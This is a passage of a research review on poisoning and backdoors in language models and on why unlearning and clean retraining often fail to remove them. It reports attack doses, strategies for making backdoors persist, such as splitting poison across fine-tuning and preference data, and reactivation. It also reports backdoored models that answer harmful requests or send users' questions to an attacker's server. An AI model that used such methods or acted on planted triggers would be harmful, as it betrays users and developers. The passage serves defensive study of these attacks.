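Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But different users make different requests, so the single-try rate is a better starting point for estimating the attacker's chances. With the rare string, that rate is 1.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which is the chance of success when one user makes one request. Over 32 unrelated requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%, about four times the published 10.5%.

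### A backdoor that disappeared

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a jailbreak backdoor in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights during supervised fine-tuning. The training set included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added a trigger phrase to 90 of these requests (2%) and replaced the refusals with harmful answers, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

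They then applied two versions of clean preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model directly on the pairs of answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model, trained on the pairs, to score answers. Both versions drove the success rate to near zero in every model. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals made no difference after clean DPO.

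The result changed when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs and none of the refusals gave 92.8%. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poisoned data between the two datasets is the better strategy, but the percentages refer to datasets that may differ in size, so the two attacks didn't necessarily use the same number of poisoned examples.

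The PPO results are stronger evidence that the effects of poisoning two training stages can combine. Poisoning only 5% of the preference pairs or only 2% of the refusals had almost no effect. Doing both produced a strong attack in the larger models, though not in the smallest. A developer who tested each dataset separately would have judged both harmless.

### Why the results differ

| | Hu and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues |
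|---|---|---|
| Stage poisoned | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Dose | About 500,000 documents | About 23 to 180 examples |
| Form of the poison | Declarations worked, demonstrations hardly did | Demonstrations |
| Behaviour | Run the attacker's command | Comply with harmful requests |
| Clean training afterwards | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Preference training |
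| Measure | At least one hit in 32 tries, and single tries | Share of 250 harmful requests answered |
| Result | Up to 92.7%, or 50.9% for a single try | Near zero |

The results most likely differ because the two backdoors produce different behaviours. Both groups took their preference data from the same public collection, which rewards harmless answers to people's questions. Training on those pairs teaches a model not to comply with harmful requests, while the jailbreak backdoor makes it comply. The training therefore changes the same weights, even though the pairs don't include the trigger. The pairs contain little or nothing about downloading scripts, so training on them doesn't affect the command backdoor.

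Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports this. They planted four behaviours at the same stage and dose, then applied the same clean training, which removed only the jailbreak. This result also shows that planting a backdoor in pretraining isn't enough to protect it from later clean training. The evidence would be stronger if their models had been able to write coherent harmful answers.

Behaviour can't be the whole explanation, since Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors survived even training aimed at the bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues used far more malicious data than Sanderson and colleagues, so the amount may matter too. A small amount can plant a backdoor that doesn't last.

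The results conflict even less when the form of the poison is taken into account. Sanderson and colleagues used demonstrations, and the demonstrations that Hu and colleagues used also had very little effect after clean training. Nobody has yet tested whether a declared rule about harmful requests would survive preference training.

The measurement method explains only the weaker results. A single-try success rate of 1.8%, as with the rare string, would mean four or five successes in 250 requests, which many people would call near zero. But a rate of 50.9% would be obvious even in a small test.

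### Is a small, fixed number of documents enough?

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a gibberish backdoor regardless of the model's size, but they tested their models before any post-training. Hu and colleagues also used small amounts of poisoned data, and they tested their models after post-training.

| Poison | Approximate tokens | Behaviour | Tested after post-training? | Result |
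|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | Gibberish | No | Worked at every size |
| 0.001% of the data (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 million | Gibberish | Yes | Survived |
| 250 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 50,000 | Malicious command | Yes | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | Malicious command | Yes | 1.4% with 32 tries |
| 50,000 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 10 million | Malicious command | Yes | 0.8% with 32 tries |

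The last two rows are for the 4-billion model with the rare string. With the trigger, 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%) produced the command at least once in 32 tries, while the same tasks without the trigger never did. The single-try rate was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. This was a single training run, and the backdoor did slightly worse in a run with 20 times as many documents, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The result is some evidence that a trace of the backdoor can survive at this dose, but the attack is far from dependable.

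Counting documents exaggerates the contrast between Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, because Souly and colleagues' documents were about eight times as long. Their 250 documents contain about as many tokens as Hu and colleagues' 2,500. That much text was enough for a gibberish backdoor but not for a useful command backdoor. Post-training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived it with only about twice as much text. The number of documents an attacker needs probably depends heavily on the behaviour the backdoor is meant to trigger.

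This doesn't refute the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, because the small-dose runs are too noisy to test it. In one, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare string. Models of the same size trained with ten times as many poisoned documents, in a larger training set, averaged 4.0%.

### Dormant or removed?

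A backdoor can remain in a model even when its success rate is near zero. Suppose further clean training raises the spam filter's weight on x₁ from 3 to 10. The spam message at (0.6, 0.4) now scores 4.7. The trigger phrase's weight hasn't changed, so adding the phrase still subtracts 4, which lowers the score to 0.7. The filter blocks the message, and the backdoor seems to be gone. But a milder spam message at (0.4, 0.6) scores 2.3 without the phrase and −1.7 with it, so the phrase still gets that message through.

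Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, set a stricter standard for removal. The repaired model must give the same outputs as a model that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. In practice nobody has that clean model, so they tried to reactivate the backdoor by fine-tuning repaired image classifiers for a few rounds on data that included a small number of poisoned images. This fine-tuning mostly fails to implant a backdoor in an unpoisoned model, so a sharp rise in the attack's success rate suggests that the repair left part of the backdoor in place.

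The table shows averages over ten kinds of backdoor. SAU is an earlier repair method, and BI-BAU is the paper's own. The idealised repair assumes the owner has real triggered images to train against.

| Repair | Success rate after repair | After attempted reactivation |
|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Idealised | 0.4% | 10.0% |

SAU cut the success rate of one simple backdoor to 3.0%, but reactivation raised it to 96.9%. Even the idealised repair failed against one of the ten, where the rate rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that read both images and text. As few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high success rate after repairs that delete suspicious parts of the network.

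These tests used deliberate repairs rather than ordinary clean training, and most were on small image models. The closest evidence for language models comes from Sanderson and colleagues, who say that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. In their two-stage experiments, they applied the poisoned preference data directly to the backdoored model, with no clean training in between, so the experiments don't really test this claim.

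Their three-stage experiment is a better test, and it suggests the opposite. They planted the backdoor in fine-tuning, applied clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. PPO did not restore the backdoor, although it had done so without the clean DPO stage. Clean DPO may therefore have removed the backdoor fairly thoroughly, or at least prevented this method from restoring it.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for model owners who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The owner plants a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one as well. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and training it away stopped nearly all the rest from working. In one repaired model, the middle layers still showed signs of recognising the original trigger,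 although the model behaved normally. They didn't test whether such a trace makes the backdoor easier to revive.

Clean training can also activate a dormant backdoor by itself. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught two models to send the user's question to an attacker's server and use its reply. At the start of reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time, so an ordinary test would probably have missed it. The server returned correct answers, taken largely from public datasets. Training compared several attempts at the same question and reinforced the better ones, so it rewarded the rare attempts that had used the server.

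With the open model Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed at zero for 144 training steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. It reached about 20% on new kinds of question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 98% in training and 13% on new questions. In terms of the earlier formula, the clean gradient had come to point the same way as the backdoor's. With a weaker version of the backdoor, planted with less poison, the rate never climbed.

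While the backdoor grows, the attacker only has to keep the server accessible to the model. Some of the harm can outlast the server. When the server's replies to Qwen3-8B included praise for one brand of 3D printer, the share of the model's answers about printers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, even when the model didn't contact the server. The same attack failed with Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the advertising.

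## Why does machine unlearning leave the effects of poisoned data in place?

Machine unlearning has an advantage over ordinary clean training because the owner has already found the poisoned examples. Retraining without them removes their effects, but takes about as much computation as the original training. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods that need less computation against four kinds of poison, and none removed the effects of all four.

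The test favoured the model's owner, because the forget set contained every poisoned example and nothing else, and each method could use up to 10% as much computing as the original training. For a large language model, even 10% would be very expensive.

### Eight methods and four poisons

The eight methods fall into five families.

| Family | Methods | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | Gradient descent, noisy gradient descent, CFk | Continues training on the remaining data. The noisy version adds random noise to each update, and CFk trains only the last three layers |
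| Reversing gradients | Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | Changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. NegGrad+ also trains on the remaining data |
| Resetting layers | EUk | Gives the last three layers new random weights and retrains them on the remaining data |
| Student-teacher training | SCRUB | Trains a copy to agree with the original model on the remaining data and disagree with it on the forget set |
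| Damping weights | SSD | Shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole |

Pawelczyk and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They also used GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, which they fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether a review is positive or negative. They typically averaged eight runs for images and five for text.

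The four poisons differ in purpose and in how much computing they take to make:

- Targeted poison makes the image classifier mislabel one chosen picture. The researchers used gradient matching, which took about half an hour.
- Backdoor poison makes GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contain the word "Disney". It consists of up to 355 mislabelled training reviews and took about seven minutes.
- Indiscriminate poison lowers the image classifier's accuracy on everything. The attacker first finds a set of weights that performs badly, then alters training images until their gradients cancel those of the clean images at those weights, so that training tends to settle there. This took about a week.
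- Gaussian poison is random noise added to training examples. It does no noticeable harm, but it leaves a trace that the researchers can measure. It took a minute or less.

### Accuracy recovers, but other effects remain

Further training on clean data worked best against indiscriminate poison. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy with 1,250 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the training set.

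| Treatment | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62% |
| Further training, all layers | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% |
| Further training, last three layers | 63.80% |
| Resetting the last three layers | 43.26% |
| Noisy further training, gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% (chance) |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24% |

Further training restored 17.07 of the 19.62 percentage points of accuracy lost to the poison, or 87%. Most of the gain came in the first two passes through the data, which brought accuracy to 83.48%. Accuracy reached 86.45% after eight passes, and the last two added only 0.24 points. More training of the same kind would probably close the remaining gap slowly, if at all.

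SCRUB restored about three-quarters of the loss. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it "completely fails" against this poison, which seems too harsh given their own figures.

The two methods that changed only the last three layers made the model worse. Resetting the same layers in a classifier with Gaussian poison left its accuracy at about 88%, so resetting them doesn't normally ruin a model. The most likely explanation is that indiscriminate poison damages the earlier layers, which neither method changes.

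Further training typically failed against targeted poison. The classifier stayed accurate on ordinary pictures but still mislabelled the targeted one, so an owner who judged the repair by overall accuracy would think it had worked. Gradient ascent undid some of the targeted poison but lowered the classifier's accuracy by well over 10 points.

The choice of poisons limits what can be concluded from these results. Gradient matching failed on about 71% of the pictures the researchers tried to target, so the result for targeted poison comes from the remaining 29%. For indiscriminate poison, they put no limit on how much an image could change, because small changes have little effect when so few images are poisoned. They accept that such an attack may be unrealistic. A person checking the data might well notice the images, but the attack is still a fair test of unlearning.

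Results for images also didn't carry over to text. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of Gaussian and targeted poison in the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. Resetting layers reduced Gaussian poison in a version of GPT-2 that outputs only a label. In the version that writes its answer as text, resetting layers cut accuracy to zero, probably because the reset layers could no longer produce sensible text. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers and also found that success at removing poison depended heavily on the type of attack. An owner who doesn't know what the poison was meant to do has little basis for choosing a method.

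### A test with planted noise

Gaussian poison makes it possible to measure what remains in a model even when its behaviour looks normal. The researchers save the noise ξ that they add to each training example. After unlearning, they return to the clean version of the example and calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the same kind of gradient that an evasion attack uses. They then compute

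I = (g · ξ) / (ε × ‖g‖),

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no connection with the noise, g · ξ is a sum of independent random numbers with fixed multipliers. Dividing by ε‖g‖ gives that sum a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model did train on the noisy example, its loss tends to fall as the clean example moves towards the noisy one, which shifts the mean away from zero. The measured shift is negative for this reason, and only its size matters here.

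For example, suppose an auditor had added noise of (0.12, −0.05), with ε = 0.1, to the spam message at (0.6, 0.4), whose gradient was (−1.13, +0.76). Then g · ξ is about −0.174, ‖g‖ is about 1.36, and I is about −1.28. A standard normal value is at least that far from zero about one time in five, so a single message is too little evidence, and the auditor needs the average over many messages.

In the image classifier, the average over 750 noisy images was 0.346 from zero before unlearning and 0.234 after unlearning by noisy further training, which removed about a third of the shift. If nothing of the noise remained, the average would usually lie within 0.07 of zero. The remaining shift is far too large to be chance, although it is tiny for any one image.

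Pawelczyk and colleagues mostly report a detection rate instead of the average. The auditor sets a threshold that only 1% of unused noise samples would exceed, which for a standard normal distribution is 2.33. If training shifted the mean by μ, the share of training noise that exceeds the threshold is

1 − Φ(2.33 − μ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With a shift of 0.4, this is 1 − Φ(1.93), or about 2.7%. In a set of 1,000 noisy training examples, the auditor would flag 27 instead of the 10 expected by chance.

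These are measured rates for the image classifier with 750 noisy images:

| Treatment | Test accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8% |
| Further training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Resetting the last three layers | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy further training | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% |

Further training removed none of the trace, although it was the best method against indiscriminate poison. Noisy further training removed most of it but left accuracy 2.6 points lower than retraining did. It worked less well on film reviews. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned, it cut accuracy from 88.5% to 81.4%, and with 1.5% poisoned it didn't reduce the trace at all.

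The test lets a model's owner plant noise on purpose and then check whether an unlearning method removes its influence. It can't find an attacker's poison, because it requires knowing the exact noise that was added. A trace that survives unlearning shows that the examples still influence the model. The trace does no harm in itself, and it doesn't show that an attacker could use that influence.

### Why ordinary membership tests missed the trace

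Researchers often check unlearning with membership inference. The simplest test classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. When Pawelczyk and colleagues applied this test after unlearning, most of the methods they tried appeared to have worked.

Even before unlearning, when the model had certainly trained on the examples, the membership test did little better than chance at identifying them at a 1% false-positive rate. A good classifier has a low loss on many images it has never trained on, so a low loss is weak evidence that an image was in the training set. Stronger membership tests exist, but they usually require training hundreds of extra models for comparison. The noise test requires only one, because the researchers chose a signal that would be easy to find.

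The same reasoning applies to any check on a repair. Passing a test means something only if the unrepaired model fails it.

### Did the poison move the model too far?

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for these failures. The first is that poisoned data moves the model's weights too far for an owner with a limited budget to move them back. To test this, they trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on image features from a clean ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned examples changed the retrained weights much more than removing 384 ordinary ones.

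But distance can't be the main reason. Further training repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poison, even though that poison had harmed the image classifier the most. The same training left the effect of Gaussian poison unchanged, although it had hardly affected accuracy.

The second explanation is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects. For example, training on clean mail did not change the poisoned spam filter's weight of −4 on its trigger phrase. One training step on a correctly labeled spam message that contains the phrase, at a learning rate of 0.1, does change the weight, to about −3.9.

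For the second explanation, Pawelczyk and colleagues used linear regression on 10,000 artificial examples with 1,000 features, of which only the first 50 varied much. They poisoned 1,000 of the examples. The updates from clean data were almost at right angles to the change needed to remove the poison. For comparison, they removed 3,200 ordinary examples. They chose that number because it required an equally large change, which separates the effect of direction from that of distance.

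But linear regression of this kind has a single best solution, so the right angle only slows clean training, which would still reach that solution eventually. The poison in this experiment was also indiscriminate, the one kind that clean training mostly repaired in the real image classifier. The two results could both hold if a network can regain its accuracy without its weights returning to where retraining would have put them. Pawelczyk and colleagues didn't measure the angle in a deep network, so their evidence for the second explanation is suggestive at best.

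*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from eight backdoors in language models of about 1 to 8 billion weights. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words and a simple effect, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. Further training on clean text left the backdoors as strong as before. The researchers then trained the models on similar text in which 1% of the samples contained one trigger followed by the normal continuation. This removed the targeted backdoor within 20 updates. Both methods used the same amount of training, so the difference came from including the trigger. The second explanation predicts this result, although Bouger and colleagues didn't measure the angle either.

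### Why reversing the gradients doesn't reverse the training

If clean data can't push the weights in the right direction, an alternative is gradient ascent, which trains in reverse on the poisoned examples. The original version stored every update during training and later subtracted those that involved the examples to be forgotten, which takes far too much memory for large models. The usual version calculates new gradients using the finished model's weights. These differ from the gradients during training because the weights have changed since, so *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning in language models, says that gradient ascent is not the inverse of training.

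Gradient ascent also has the wrong aim. It makes the model do badly on the forget set, while a retrained model might do well on it. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove this for forget sets chosen at random. For a retrained model, the probability that accuracy on the forget set differs from accuracy on new test data by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²),

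where n is the size of the forget set. With 750 examples and ε = 0.05, this is about 4.7%. So if the retrained model is 90% accurate on new images, it will almost certainly be at least 85% accurate on the forgotten ones. Driving that accuracy down moves the model away from the retrained one. Gaussian poison is close to this case, because the images come from a random selection and keep their correct labels.

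The owner can't rely on stopping the ascent at the right moment. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran it on a small image classifier with many settings, and most runs either left the model nearly unchanged or broke it. Some runs seemed to forget 10 random images, but the owner would have needed to know the right learning rate and stopping point in advance. The researchers also show that in logistic regression, for forget sets of certain sizes, combining ascent on the forget set with training on the remaining data moves the model away from the retrained solution, no matter when the owner stops.

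Backdoor examples aren't random, and a retrained model really should disagree with their false labels. Here the problem is what the model learns instead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, describe how gradient ascent can redirect a trigger to a new wrong answer. Suppose a backdoored news classifier reads a world-news story that contains the trigger and gives these probabilities:

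| Topic | Probability | Change in raw score from one ascent step |
|---|---|---|
| Sports (the attacker's label) | 0.90 | −0.10η |
| Business | 0.07 | +0.07η |
| World (correct) | 0.02 | +0.02η |
| Science and technology | 0.01 | +0.01η |

The last column follows from the formula for the loss, with η as the step size. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score for Business rises 3.5 times as much as the score for the correct label. After enough steps, the trigger may cause the model to label the story Business. The attack success rate counts only stories that the model labels Sports, so it would fall to near zero even though the trigger still caused errors.

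SSD, which damps weights, fails for a different reason. Earlier researchers found that it could remove some backdoors, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it left their poisons in place, possibly, they suggest, because their attacks were more adversarial. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, offer a more specific explanation. If every poisoned image carries the same patch, a few parts of the network may be responsible for detecting it, and damping those parts removes the backdoor. The effects of corruptions with nothing in common, such as Gaussian noise that differs for every image, are probably spread over many weights, so SSD would have no small group to shrink.

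### How far do the results reach?

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran small experiments. They used CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, and GPT-2, which is tiny beside current language models. Even in the paper's January 2026 revision, the largest model has only 355 million weights. The poison made up between about 1% and 2.5% of the data, far more than the 0.00016% that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a gibberish backdoor in pretraining. The results therefore don't show how hard it would be to unlearn 250 documents among billions.

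The text experiments also concern fine-tuning, where retraining takes fairly little compute. An owner who finds poison in a fine-tuning set can go back to the model from before fine-tuning and train it again on clean examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues didn't test unlearning on poison in pretraining data, where it would be most valuable because pretraining takes far more compute to repeat.

Scale could make the effects of poison easier or harder to remove. Large models learn from fewer examples, so they may also learn to ignore a trigger from fewer examples, as the quick success of Bouger and colleagues suggests. But a larger model also has more directions in which clean data doesn't push it. At any size, success on one kind of poison probably doesn't tell us much about the others, since results differed so much across even two small models and four poisons.

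### What newer methods require the owner to know

Newer methods mostly do better by using more information. In Chapagain and colleagues' trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning, for example, the owner inserts the trigger into a copy of a clean text and trains the model to treat the two versions alike. The training objective rewards correct answers on clean text, matching output probabilities for the two versions, and similar internal representations of them. It also penalizes moving far from the original weights. The model thus learns how to respond when the trigger appears, while gradient ascent only discourages one answer.

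The researchers tested their method on 45 combinations of five language models, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger. They compared each model's accuracy on triggered text with that of a model retrained on clean data. Their method came closer to the retrained model than the strongest rival did in 30 combinations. In one of the 45, it was 0.36 points from the retrained model's accuracy and the rival was 12.10 points away, but the rival's result varied enormously between runs. In another of the 30 wins, both methods did badly, leaving accuracy 31.7 points below the retrained model's with the new method and 32.6 points below with the rival. The new method beat the rival in only 17 combinations on a narrower measure, how often the model still gave the attacker's label.

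The owner doesn't have to know the trigger in advance. Chapagain and colleagues used an existing program to find clusters of suspicious training examples, then estimated the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that were unusually common in them. They didn't measure how accurate this detection was, so a poor result could mean that the repair failed or that it targeted the wrong trigger.

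Bouger and colleagues need even less information about the attack. When they removed one backdoor, others often disappeared too, even though the training didn't include their triggers. In models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing either one removed the other. The researchers suggest using this effect as a defence, much as Huang and colleagues did with agents. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when the other kinds were removed. All the triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences, and an attacker could choose a different kind of trigger.

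| Method | What the owner must have | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chapagain and colleagues | Clean text and a good estimate of the trigger | Depends on how well the owner detects poisoned examples |
| Bouger and colleagues | One backdoor the owner knows, and ordinary text | May not work on triggers of a different form |
| Schoepf and colleagues, who redirect the corruption into added neurons and then switch them off | The training data and some of the poisoned examples | Tested on small image tasks |

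Another approach, *Delta-Influence* (2024), traces the poison's effect back to the training examples responsible, using as little as one affected input. It only identifies those examples, so the owner still has to retrain the model or unlearn them afterwards.

Even perfect knowledge of the trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, trained backdoored image classifiers to give the correct answer when the trigger was present. This usually cut the trigger's success rate to about chance. They then searched for other small changes to the image that pushed the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger, and these changes often still produced the attacker's label. After one established repair method, the original trigger worked 7–10% of the time and the alternatives worked 63–85%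 of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because evasion attacks can also push clean classifiers towards a chosen label, and the changes here were fairly large (up to 32 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale). Abad and colleagues' main results show that the original trigger does nothing to a clean model, but the more important comparison would be the same guided search on a clean model. Without that comparison, some of the 63–85% may be ordinary weakness to altered inputs rather than a leftover backdoor. The alternatives were also specific to each image, so an attacker would need access to the model and would have to compute them one by one, which takes far more effort than adding a known trigger.

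### Does a repair have to match retraining?

Some researchers use these methods to make the model match one that was never trained on the poison, while others use them to stop the bad behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only the first use should count as machine unlearning. They would call the second suppression, editing or alignment, depending on how it works.

One definition they give makes the first goal precise. Training involves chance, so let X be the model after unlearning and Y a model retrained without the forget set. For every property S that a model could have,

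Pr(X has S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(Y has S) + δ,

and the same must hold with X and Y exchanged. Suppose that a retrained model never obeys the attacker's trigger. The first term on the right is then zero, so the probability that the unlearned model obeys it is at most δ. Nobody has to know the trigger for this to hold. The approximate methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested offer no such guarantee for deep networks, and Chapagain and colleagues say explicitly that theirs is not a formal guarantee of deletion.

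Yoon and colleagues use poisoning as one of their main examples because its effects go beyond the poisoned data. A model that can't reproduce any poisoned document may still respond to the trigger. Yoon and colleagues recommend measuring the planted behaviour directly, comparing the result with a reference model, and checking whether a little further training brings the behaviour back. Zhu and colleagues did this kind of check when they tried to reactivate repaired backdoors.

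An owner may care about whether a model does harm rather than whether it matches a clean model. A harmless trace of Gaussian noise, for example, fails the strict definition of unlearning, but no customer would notice it. Yoon and colleagues accept that stopping an output is often enough, but add that this doesn't show that the data's influence is gone. This matters more for a backdoor than for most unwanted outputs because the owner can't try every possible trigger. Finding no bad behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, and similarity to a clean model is a useful substitute.

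Matching retraining can also remove useful skills that suppression would preserve. If a contractor's dataset taught a model useful programming skills as well as a backdoor, matching a model retrained without that dataset would remove the skills learned only from it.

A more practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or the last version saved before the data arrived. The saved version works well for poisoned fine-tuning data, but an owner who has one can usually redo the fine-tuning instead of unlearning. For poisoned pretraining data, the owner would have to test the unlearning method on a smaller model and trust that the result carries over to the larger one. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that results often didn't carry over even from one task to another.

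## What if the poison is only partly known, or the deletion request is itself an attack?

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the model's owner a complete list of the poisoned examples. A real owner is more likely to have found only some of them, perhaps by checking a random sample of the training data. Even retraining from scratch without those examples can leave the harm in place. Many owners also have to accept deletion requests from people who supplied their data, and an attacker can use these to raise the owner's costs or switch on a backdoor.

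### When some of the poison stays hidden

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, or 1%. They turned about three pixels white in the corner of each poisoned image and gave all 500 the same label. They then tested several repair methods with 10% of the poisoned images identified, then 20%, and so on up to 100%.

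When the owner knew fewer than 80% of the poisoned images, retraining without the known ones brought no improvement. Knowing 80% was still not enough to undo the damage, even though only 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set, remained.

The spam filter shows why so few leftover poisoned examples are enough to keep an attack working. Suppose an attacker plants 500 emails that contain a trigger phrase and are labeled "wanted", and the owner finds and removes 400. The other 100 are still the only training emails that contain the phrase, so the retrained filter again learns that the phrase means wanted mail and applies this to every future message that contains it.

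If a backdoor takes about m examples to plant and the attacker has planted n, the owner has to find more than a fraction 1 − m/n of them to remove it. With m = 100 and n = 500, that means more than 80%. Real backdoors have no such sharp threshold, but the formula shows why extra poison makes a backdoor harder to remove. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed only 250 documents. If an attacker planted 2,500, an owner who found 90% of them would still retrain on 250.

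Goel and colleagues also tried swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Retraining helped steadily more as the owner found more of these errors, presumably because the correctly labelled cats counteracted the remaining mislabelled ones. Schoepf and colleagues found the same pattern. Leftover poison does the most damage when the examples share a feature, because the model can learn that feature from a few of them. Random labelling errors mostly affect only the mislabelled examples.

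When part of the poison is unknown, a repair that perfectly imitates retraining on the remaining data would keep the backdoor. Goel and colleagues therefore reject retraining as the standard for a repair in this case, as does *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

### Why damping weights can work

SSD, the weight-damping method, removed the white-pixel backdoor when the owner knew only 10% of the poisoned images. Every poisoned image had the same white pixels, so 50 of them were enough to identify much the same weights as all 500 would have. SSD doesn't train on the remaining data, so the undiscovered poisoned images there can't restore the backdoor.

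Goel and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the ratio of each weight's importance for the known bad examples to its importance for the other data. A few weights had ratios of around 800 with the backdoor, but none reached 200 with the swapped labels, where SSD did nothing to repair the confusion between cats and dogs.

SSD also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on a version with 100 classes. The usual remedy is further training on the remaining data, but that data still contains the hidden poison.

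The exception therefore applies when the poisoned examples share a simple signal, a small group of weights responds to it, and the known examples are typical of the rest. A random check of the data should produce a typical sample, but an owner who learns of the poison from one suspicious website might find only one of several triggers. Even a complete list of the poisoned examples doesn't guarantee that the poison can be removed, since SSD left Pawelczyk and colleagues' poisons in place.

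In a test where the model classified lymph node scans as cancerous or not, SCRUB also worked when few of the poisoned images were known. With only two classes, training the model away from a wrong answer leads it to the right one, but with ten classes it may lead to another wrong answer.

*Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) builds on these results with an automatic search for how strongly to damp. It damps more weights until the model stops giving the attacker's answer on most of the known poison. It works well when poisoned examples share a trigger but fails on random labelling errors. Schoepf and colleagues' later method redirects the corruption into added neurons and can train on the contaminated data, which keeps the model accurate. In tests with 10% to 100% of the bad data known, it was the only method that did well on backdoors, swapped classes and random errors.

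Owners could also use the known poison to look for the rest, but Goel and colleagues think this may be impossible when the known set is small and the changes are subtle. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so even a full set of 500 examples is little to learn from.

### Retraining only part of a model

When the owner does know what to delete, sharded training can make exact unlearning cheaper. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed it for people who withdraw their personal data. It works in four steps:

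1. Divide the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without sharing anything between the models.
3. Answer each query by letting the models vote.
4. When someone asks for a deletion, remove their data and retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

Within each shard, the owner also adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. The owner can then restart training from the last copy saved before the deleted example was added.

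With 20 shards, deleting one bad document means retraining on about 5% of the data. But if K documents are spread at random over S shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The expected share of the data in affected shards is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ.

| Documents to delete, with 20 shards | Expected share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
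| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 250 | 99.9997% |

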